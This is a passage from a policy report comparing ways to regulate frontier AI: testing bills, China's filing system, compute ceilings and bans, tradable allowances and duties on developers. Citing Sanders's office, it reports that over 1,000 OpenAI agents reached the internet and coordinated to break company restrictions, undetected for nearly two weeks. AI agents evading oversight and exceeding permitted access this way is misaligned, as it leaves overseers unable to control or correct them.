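The plan in *Certified Safe* has strong training and release gates but no separate company license, although the board considers a developer's experience when deciding how closely to supervise it. *Certified Safe* rates one gap in the plan as deep. On the day training ends, a company could secretly copy the model and let its engineers use it without a certificate. The plan's main remedy is to protect employees who report this.

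### A bill that requires tests but not approval

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with Senate bill S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a Department of Energy program, within 90 days of becoming law, to test any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it.

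Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over whatever it needs, which may include the system's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its design and training. The duty starts early, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin a covered training run. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and releasing the weights to the public counts as deployment. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, but it is unclear whether that would deter a large developer.

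In return, the developer gets a formal report on the risks the testers found. The testers may work with classified information, and the bill requires them to match the methods real attackers would use to get around safeguards.

The bill's wording does not let the government refuse a model. It contains no application, no standard for passing and no step at which the Secretary approves or rejects a model. Suppose the invented developer hands over its weights, answers every question and receives a report that its model can plan attacks on power grids. It would still be allowed to release the model the next day, because the bill makes release depend on participation, not on the test results. The Secretary could perhaps delay a release by asking for more material, since a developer that has not answered is not in compliance. But each request must be necessary for the program, and a court might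 not accept unfavorable test results as a reason. The bill is also vague on whether the tests must be finished before release.

S. 2938 therefore does not create a license in the sense used here. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blogger's reading of the bill, takes a similar view of the Department's formal powers. But the blogger calls the duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, a de facto regulatory scheme and is certain it would grow into active regulation.

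That prediction has some support in the text. Within 360 days the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The program must also develop options, including nationalization, for responding if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The senators had proposed licensing outright in 2023, but now the Department would only make recommendations about it. A defender could say that this is the right order, because Congress would learn what the tests can detect before giving anyone a veto based on them. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended the same order. But the program would probably take years to lead to a licensing law, and in the meantime a developer could lawfully release a model that had failed every test.

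### China's filing system

China already requires providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people to go through a filing procedure with the internet regulator. If an application only calls a model that has already completed filing, its provider goes through a lighter procedure, called registration, with the regulator's local office. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Once an application is online, its provider must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

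The numbers are growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The first ten months of 2026 added 497 filings, more than the 446 added in all of 2025. In September and October alone, 133 services completed filing, about two a day. They included three that run on phones and one designed for humanlike conversation.

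Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative AI product also needs two filings, one for its algorithm with the central regulator and one for the service with the provincial office.

Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counted 201 filed models in Beijing, of which 92 were developed independently and 109 were fine-tuned (given further training) from models already on the register. So a company that retrains somebody else's model may need its own filing, while one that only calls the model can use registration. This distinction is sensible for changes to the model itself, but it would do less about the drug-discovery agent, because the customer changed the agent's tools but not its weights.

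The Chinese term for this procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* classes it as a business registration requirement. Recording a form should not take months, however, and GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported the new average in Beijing as an achievement, along with one-to-one guidance for applicants. If officials can spend two months on a filing that a public service is supposed to complete, the procedure works much like a release approval for that service. It is not a company license, since a provider with several services files each of them, and it includes nothing like an approval requirement for training.

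The system's strictness is harder to judge. The regulator's notices give the number of services that got through, but no test results or number of refusals, so the total of 1,245 could reflect careful review or automatic approval. The criterion for who must file shows that the state is mainly concerned with influence over the public. A powerful model used only inside a company, or sold to twenty laboratories, might never meet it. China's experience is good evidence that a government can process a large number of AI services before or around their launch, but weak evidence that officials can recognize a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

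### Harm that nobody can pay for

The best argument for prior approval is that compensation after the fact has limits. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a court can take no more than the company has, so the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will stop spending on safety long before society would want it to. And if the damage is a pandemic, even a company rich enough to pay for it could not undo the deaths.

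Recalls don't solve this either, because nobody can retrieve every copy of a model's weights once they are published. Anyone who wants to stop an open model from spreading has to act before its release.

The second half of the argument is that prior approval makes developers provide evidence about their models, because without it they get no permission. A developer knows how its model behaved in training, which tests it failed and what its engineers are worried about. Under a law that acts after release, the government has to discover this itself, often against the company's resistance. *Certified Safe* expects that developers who need approval would also invest in better tests, since they would need them to sell anything.

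Its historical example is a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, which an American company sold in 1937 after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed over 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

This example supports the principle of approval more strongly than its application to AI. Chemists in 1937 knew how to test a liquid for toxicity, but the company hadn't done it. A frontier AI developer may run every known test on a model and still miss the danger. Approval might then do little except delay products and give the public false confidence.

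A poor test can still be worth requiring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. The authority refuses 27 models, 8 dangerous and 19 harmless, and approves 173, of which 2 are dangerous. Most refusals are mistakes, yet the share of dangerous models on the market falls from 5 percent to a little over 1 percent. Nineteen needless refusals are far too many if the harm is an embarrassing chatbot, but worth accepting if it's a pandemic. That is why Anderljung and colleagues rightly limit licensing to the most severe risks. The argument fails, though, if the tests catch hardly anything, or if developers learn to pass them without making their models safer.

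Aviation shows both the promise and the danger of approval regimes. *Certified Safe* points out that, as of 2024, US commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane. Boeing had persuaded the agency to waive one requirement and, according to *Certified Safe*, covered up what it knew about unsafe systems. An approval regime makes the developer hand over evidence but can't guarantee that the evidence is truthful, and models are much harder to inspect than airplanes.

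### One approval, many uses

A model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. An official who approves the drug-discovery model for general release has tested, at best, a sample of its uses. The approval remains valid when a customer gives the agent control of a computer network, but it does not establish that this use is safe. An official might also refuse a model because strangers could misuse it, even though three trained chemists in a locked laboratory could use it without much risk.

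Anderljung and colleagues concede that risk often depends on context and that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough. They suggest repeating a light version of the risk assessment every three months or so, to take account of new techniques that make a released model more capable. This helps with changes that affect every user, but not much with one customer's unusual setup, which the developer may never hear about.

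*Certified Safe* addresses the objection by tying each certificate to a deployment environment, which is a compromise. A card that permits "public chat and access for software developers" covers so many uses that the objection still stands. Limiting the card to twenty named laboratories and three tools meets the objection, but it turns the card into a scope permit and leaves the authority with all the work of amending it.

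The objection is strongest for dangers that depend on where a model is used, such as bad medical advice, unfair hiring decisions or a network failure, and whole-model approval is poorly suited to these. The objection is much weaker for dangers that are present wherever the model is used. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, so can every product built on it, and it makes more sense to check the model once than to check a thousand applications. Theft of the model also belongs in this group, because no rule about uses can prevent it. Approving models is therefore justified for a short list of severe dangers, but no test could support certifying a general model as safe for everything.

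### Who still wants licenses in 2026

ControlAI proposes separate licenses for training, computing and applications. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also includes authorization. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have put testing first and left licensing to a later recommendation. Senator Marsha Blackburn cosponsored their bill, S. 2938, in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position on the Commerce Committee might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition might still stop it. By June the bill was still in committee and the Senate had not debated it (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*).

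OpenAI seems to have moved away from licensing. Its June 2026 blueprint would expand the federal role, but without the license that Altman supported in 2023. The White House order of the same month does not authorize mandatory licensing either, and the Center for AI Policy has closed.

One likely reason is that companies now have more to lose from licensing. When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, no existing model had reached its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a company could endorse approval without submitting anything it was already selling. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, so the same rule would now apply to the largest developers' main products.

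## The case for ceilings and bans

A developer that fails to get a license can hire better security staff, run more tests and apply again, but under a ceiling it has nothing to apply for. If the law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ is illegal however good the developer's safety case, and the official only has to measure the run. Similarly, a ten-ton limit on a bridge applies to every truck, regardless of the driver's skill.

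Supporters of ceilings doubt that officials can judge the safety of the most capable systems. In the earlier example of 200 models, tests that caught 80 percent of the dangerous ones still missed two. A country can tolerate that if the worst outcome is a power cut, but not if a single model could permanently take control away from people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, a developer has no good evidence of safety to submit, and an official might accept bad evidence.

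The drawback of a ceiling on computation is that it ignores other differences between systems, so it stops harmless models above the limit and allows dangerous ones below it.

### Five things a law can forbid

A cap on training compute applies before the model exists, so a developer can violate it before anyone knows what the model can do. This appeals to people who worry about theft or about accidents inside the company.

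A cap on computing speed limits the operations per second that a system may use once it is running. A system can become stronger after training, because models that reason at length before they answer tend to do better with more computation, and a company can run thousands of copies side by side. The cap needs a rule for which chips count as one system, or a developer could split a system across ten accounts and stay under the limit in each.

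A legislature can also ban named capabilities, such as helping to design a nerve agent. To enforce such a ban, somebody has to test the finished model, which raises the same difficulties as testing for approval. The ban is still a ceiling, because a developer can't excuse the capability by promising to check its customers' identities.

A ban on superintelligence prohibits the outcome that people fear most, but a developer breaks it only by succeeding, when it may be too late to enforce the ban. The law therefore has to forbid earlier steps as well. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, anyone who trains above the treaty's compute limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

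A temporary pause is a ban that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. In 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders asked AI companies to pause for at least six months (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would instead stop the construction of data centers until Congress enacts safeguards. This would restrict the supply of computing power without banning any particular model.

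### Aguirre's caps and the Institute's limits

Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and running a system at 10²⁰ operations per second. He would place anything above either cap in tier 4, his highest risk tier, and prohibit it until countries agree to lift the cap. Below the caps, his other tiers apply. The invented run uses less than a third of the operations the training cap allows, and the developer could go ahead if the authority approved its plans.

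The speed cap is generous, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed. The hypothetical model needs 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) = 10¹² operations to produce one token, so a system at the cap could produce 100 million tokens a second. It would take about 20 million people, reading nonstop at a normal speed, to keep up.

A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and his coauthors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in Berkeley, sets a much lower limit. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100 chips at half speed reach in a little over three weeks. DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), two 2025 models with public weights, already exceed that limit. People could keep using existing AI.

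The treaty draft on the book's website has the same main limit but different institutions:

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Training above 10²⁷ operations; running a system above 10²⁰ per second | Training above 10²⁴ | Training above 10²⁴; further training of an existing model above 10²³ |
| Allowed with approval | Training of tier 3 systems; deployment of tier 2 and 3 systems and perhaps some in tier 1 | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴, with monitoring | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴; 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval unless it extends the review |
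| Free | Tier 0 systems | Training below 10²² | Training below 10²² |
| Who can change the limit | Countries, by international agreement | A council that starts with the United States and China | The agency's head, for 30 days in urgent cases; after that, a majority of a 15-member council |

Under the book's draft, the invented developer could keep its existing model and train it further. A limit of 10²³ operations allows

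D = 10²³ / (6 × 5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰ tokens

or about 33 billion. That is enough to teach the model a good deal about a new branch of chemistry. The developer might also try several runs just under the limit, but it would have to report each one in advance, and the agency could refuse.

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the Institute's because the two serve different purposes. When he published it in early 2025, the largest known runs had just passed 10²⁶, so it would have stopped models that did not yet exist. Scher and colleagues set the Institute's cap below the frontier to leave a margin of safety. They say nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. Their limit gives up a great deal for no benefit if the danger begins at 10²⁸. But if it begins at 10²⁶, Aguirre's cap is too high, and safety depends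 on whether officials can judge tier 3 applications.

The book's draft also has an exception that weakens it as a ceiling. Two-thirds of the council can allow runs above 10²⁴ for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if the agency's head considers them safe. The drug-discovery developer would certainly ask for this, as would developers of general models that might help doctors, and the agency would then have to judge evidence after all.

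### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on September 23, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

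The sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence base their case partly on promises that AI companies made. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. It then points to July 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to their commitments.

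The ban covers both development and deployment. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' September 3 summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defined superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also included any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By September 23, the sponsors' release, reposted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to *exceed* human performance across *most* domains. A system that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks would have been illegal under the earlier wording but might be legal under the later one.

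The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Casar stressed to reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The bill's reach would depend heavily on how officials read the list. A literal reading would ban nearly every general model on the market, since a chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive humans. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for,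 which is much weaker than a ban.

The pause would begin immediately for advanced AI. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same as the EU's threshold. Wilkins reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) that the head of the new department could define "advanced" and adjust the threshold as the technology changes. The two accounts are consistent if 10²⁵ is only the starting point. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he still hopes for medical breakthroughs.

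The pause ends when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, rather than on a fixed date. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and the department's head could end it early by setting weak rules. A fixed date would be easier to enforce, but the pause might then end before anyone had written the rules.

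The department would be a cabinet agency with a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Wilkins adds that they would have to give the department complete access to their data centers and digital systems.

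Suppose the Act took effect when the hypothetical developer was halfway through its training run. The developer would have to stop because the run exceeds the threshold. Once the department was ready, the developer would apply for a charter, which is a license as this report uses the term, and then submit its plan. After training, it would need approval for the finished model. If tests showed that the model was superintelligent, the department could not approve it on any terms and would supervise its destruction. The bill therefore begins with a pause, then requires prior permission, and permanently bans superintelligent models.

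People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, means forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Wilkins also mentions ten-year bans on individuals working in the industry. These penalties are harsh, but a ceiling needs something like them, because a rich developer might simply pay a daily fine like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and exceed the limit anyway.

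A ban in one country leaves other countries free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The bill directs the government to seek an international ban, but doesn't make the domestic pause conditional on one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both supported slowing down if others do too. Sanders draws a comparison with the nuclear treaties between Reagan and Gorbachev.

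Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The November elections improved its chances. Wilkins wrote on November 11 that the bill was gaining support as Democrats prepared to take over Congress, though he was unsure whether moderate Democrats would back it. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, could veto it.

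In a similar effort, British lawmakers have proposed a ban on developing superintelligent AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. ControlAI, which proposed the three licenses described earlier, says it is working with legislators in other countries on such bans.

### Dividing a fixed amount of compute

A government could also cap the total computation that AI developers use and let them trade shares of that total. People call these shares tradable compute permits, but "allowance" is a better word, because the government would issue them without approving a specific activity or finding it safe. The United States has used the same method since 1995 to reduce sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants.

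Suppose the government allows 10²⁷ operations of training a year and issues 1,000 allowances for 10²⁴ operations each. A developer needs 300 allowances to train a drug-discovery model but receives only 100. Another company holds 200 and plans to use them on a chatbot that would earn it $1 million per allowance. The drug-discovery model would earn $3 million per allowance. If the developer buys the 200 allowances at $2 million each, each company is $200 million better off, the total amount of training stays the same, and no official has to decide which model is more valuable.

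The allowances limit quantity but not scope. A company with 300 of them may train a model for chemists or for burglars, and its customers may use the model for anything other laws allow.

Trading also suits sulfur dioxide better than AI. Acid rain over a wide region depends more on total emissions than on which chimneys they came from. But one training run of 10²⁷ operations may be far more dangerous than ten runs of 10²⁶, even though both use the same number of allowances. A rich company could buy all 1,000 allowances and train a single model, so the government would also need to cap each run. Expensive allowances give power companies a reason to burn cleaner fuel, but they would give AI developers a reason to get more capability out of each operation, when the cap was meant to limit capability.

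### When a cap beats a charge

Instead of capping compute, a government could charge for it and let developers decide how much to use. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares the two approaches when a regulator doesn't know exactly how much companies value the activity it wants to limit. A cap fixes the amount of activity but leaves the cost to companies uncertain, while a charge fixes the price but leaves the amount uncertain. Which is better depends on how quickly harm rises and how quickly the value to companies falls as the activity grows.

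The following numbers are invented. Let *q* be total training in a year, in units of 10²⁶ operations, and count money in billions of dollars. The regulator expects the value of one more unit to be 30 − q, but the true value may be 5 higher or 5 lower, with equal chances. One more unit does harm of 5q. On its best guess, the regulator wants training to stop where the two are equal:

30 − q = 5q, so q = 5

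A regulator can cap training at 5 units or charge $25 billion per unit. Both give the same result if it has correctly guessed how much developers value training. If they value each unit at $5 billion more than it guessed, the charge leads them to buy units until the value of another one, 35 − q in billions of dollars, falls to 25. That happens at 10 units, twice what the regulator wanted. If they value each unit at $5 billion less, they buy nothing. The cap keeps training at 5 units in both cases, fairly close to the ideal amounts of 5.8 and 4.2.

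Now reverse the two slopes, so that value falls quickly (30 − 5q) and harm rises slowly (q). The best guess is again 5 units, but the matching charge is $5 billion. The table shows how much society loses on average compared with a regulator who knew everything:

| | Loss under the cap | Loss under the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rises quickly, value falls slowly | $2.1 billion | $52.1 billion |
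| Harm rises slowly, value falls quickly | $2.1 billion | $0.1 billion |

Weitzman's general formula gives the difference:

Advantage of the charge = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here *b* is how fast the harm of each extra unit rises, *c* is how fast its value falls, and σ² (25 in this example) measures the regulator's uncertainty about that value. The cap is better when *b* is greater than *c*.

Supporters of ceilings think frontier AI belongs in the top row, because a little more capability could turn a useful assistant into something nobody can stop. For ordinary harms such as spam, a charge would probably be better. In Weitzman's basic model, uncertainty about harm makes a cap and a charge worse by the same amount, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about value. The model therefore doesn't support the common argument that we should cap the next AI model because we don't know how dangerous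 it is. A steep rise in harm does favor a cap, but the cap does no good if it is set above the point where the harm becomes catastrophic.

### Lost benefits

The main objections to ceilings are that they forbid good systems along with bad ones and that the limit means less every year. Scher and colleagues concede much of the first. They say their agreement would give up beneficial AI, cost industry and financial markets money, end the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information. They think it would also create some openings for authoritarian governments, though fewer than the current course does.

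One reply is that existing models and many narrow systems would stay in use under the Institute's agreement. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took so little computation that a new system like it would need no approval even under a limit of 10²². This helps protein research, but not a laboratory that wants one agent to read papers, plan experiments and run them. That agent needs a large general model, and under the Institute's limit nobody could train a better one than those that already exist.

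The other reply is that the danger outweighs the loss. Suppose the forbidden systems would prevent one in every hundred deaths worldwide, or about 600,000 a year, and the ceiling lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the ceiling would save 82 million lives on average, as many as the forbidden systems would save in 137 years. If the ceiling lowers the chance by only one in 100,000, it would save 82,000 lives on average, and delaying the systems by more than seven weeks would lose more lives than that.

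The case for a ceiling depends on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction, which nobody can measure. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI causes extinction at around 10 percent, but a ceiling that other countries ignore might leave that risk almost unchanged. The case for a low global ceiling is therefore much stronger than the case for the same ceiling in one country, where the loss of benefits is certain and the gain in safety may last six months.

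### Limits that go stale

If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability, then after *t* years a training run at the cap would match one that used 3ᵗ times as much computation at the start. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would match today's 10²⁶ models in a little over four years, without anyone breaking the agreement.

The authority can respond by lowering the cap. To keep capability constant, it would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After four years, 10²⁴ would have become about 1.2 × 10²², almost down to the level below which the Institute's draft now requires no permission. By then the ceiling would affect university departments and small companies, most of which have no interest in superintelligence. The book's draft at least lets the agency's head lower the limit within a day. Aguirre's cap would be harder to tighten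 if that also required an agreement among governments, though his tiers still apply to an efficient model that proves strong in all three properties.

Scher and colleagues expect models at their proposed limit to become more capable, possibly much more, even before an agreement takes effect. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, using interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. This addresses the cause of the problem, but it is the most intrusive part of their plan. A research ban requires someone to decide which ideas are too dangerous to work on, whereas counting chips does not. The ban could also affect people with no interest in AI, such as a mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply matrices.

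A less drastic reply is that the ceiling itself slows this research, because developers test new methods with large experiments that the ceiling would make illegal. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to know, and methods that work at small scale would keep improving.

Another problem with a temporary pause is that chip factories would keep working while training stopped. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a two-year pause, developers could start training runs four times as large on the day it ended, using two years of untested ideas. The Sanders-Casar bill would still require a charter and an approved plan before such a run, so the new department would face its hardest applications in its first weeks.

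## The case for duties on companies without prior permission

A government can avoid that rush of applications by imposing duties on companies instead of requiring approval. A large developer may then train and release a model without permission, but it has to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Some laws also require outside audits, and some let an official order the company to stop. The hypothetical drug-discovery developer could start its run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations right away, and officials who disliked the project would need to find a legal ground in time to interfere.

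### Why make the company the target

Ball and Ramakrishnan first criticize rules that depend on the model. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That month OpenAI released o1, which owes much of its ability to reasoning at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under the bill. Such a threshold already misses some capable models, and it will also cover ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper.

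A legislature could instead base the rules on dangerous capabilities, so that they apply to any model that can, for example, help make a bioweapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would reward ignorance, because a developer that never tested for the capability might never come under the law. For now, the public depends on developers to run those tests.

Some dangers don't belong to any one model. A spy might steal a training method rather than model weights, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models. One is a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other is a much weaker model that has some. Each may be tolerable alone, but together they could be dangerous, and an inspector who examined one model at a time would miss that.

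They are just as doubtful about regulating uses. If a model has learned to deceive people, it probably learned this in training, and its users can't detect or fix it. Rules on uses can also cover much more than they need to. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job or a service. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

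Supporters of duties without prior permission model them on bank regulation. A drug already on the market rarely becomes riskier because its manufacturer changed a procedure, so it makes sense for regulators to approve the drug. But a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing their products and a weakness in one system can spread to the others.

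The sample wording applies the rules to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under that threshold, but banking and labor law already have tests for treating such groups as one company, and there are so few frontier firms that the split would be obvious.

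Regulators would also avoid some arguments about definitions. Suppose the drug-discovery developer improves its model a little every week. Under a rule for "new models", lawyers could argue for months about which update created a new model. If the company instead has to report regularly on major new capabilities in any of its systems, nobody needs to settle that question.

These arguments are persuasive about whom to regulate, but they don't show that developers should be free to act without permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that question open. The duties they consider range from publishing information to supervision like that of nuclear plants, with operating licenses and continuous inspection. They also admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to companies far below the spending threshold. The case against requiring prior permission also needs the premise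 that officials know too little to set sensible conditions for granting it. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly support that premise by suggesting that the main task of regulation, for now, is to reduce uncertainty.

### Four laws compared

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess each model's risks, and reduce those risks. The table sets out three state laws and the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. New York's start date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

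| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Who checks | When it applies | Can anyone halt a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents | The attorney general; outside audits are optional | Since January 1, 2026 | No shutdown power |
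| New York, RAISE Act | Similar tests of compute and revenue | Similar | A new state office and the attorney general; outside audits are optional | From January 1, 2027 | No shutdown power |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar, plus a compulsory outside audit | Independent auditors and the state | The legislature passed it in spring 2026 | No shutdown power |
| European Union, AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can also designate smaller models | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Since August 2, 2025; the Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 | Yes, the Commission |

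None of these laws fully follows Ball and Ramakrishnan. California and New York look first at a model's training compute and then at the company's size, a mixture that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. The EU's trigger depends on the model alone.

The European and American laws differ most in the last column. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. Legislators in California and New York also included mandatory outside evaluation in their bills but removed it before the governors signed them. The state bills that pass tend to be modest and close to what companies already do.

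Even a modest bill can fail. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In Europe, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. If the Commission later has serious concerns, the AI Act lets it demand documents and evaluate the model itself. It can also ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that ignores one of these requests risks a fine.

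### Regulating the auditors

Two California bills would regulate those who check AI developers, but neither would require developers to get permission before a release. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state before carrying out certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct by an auditor.

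The two bills address a problem with every law in the table. A published safety plan is worth little unless someone outside the company checks whether the company follows it, and an auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason to be lenient.

### The Frontier Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would impose duties on AI companies at the federal level. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

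| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outsider audit each year whether it did; register |
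| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the precautions are good enough |

The invented developer would probably be in the lowest tier. Its run uses 100,000 chips for seventy days, or 168 million chip-hours, which cost about $340 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If it spent the same amount again on staff and failed runs, its total spending would still be well below $1 billion. It would have to publish a report on the model, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit.

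One clause of the bill is closer to a registration requirement than a license, although it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement contains only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives no grounds for refusing it.

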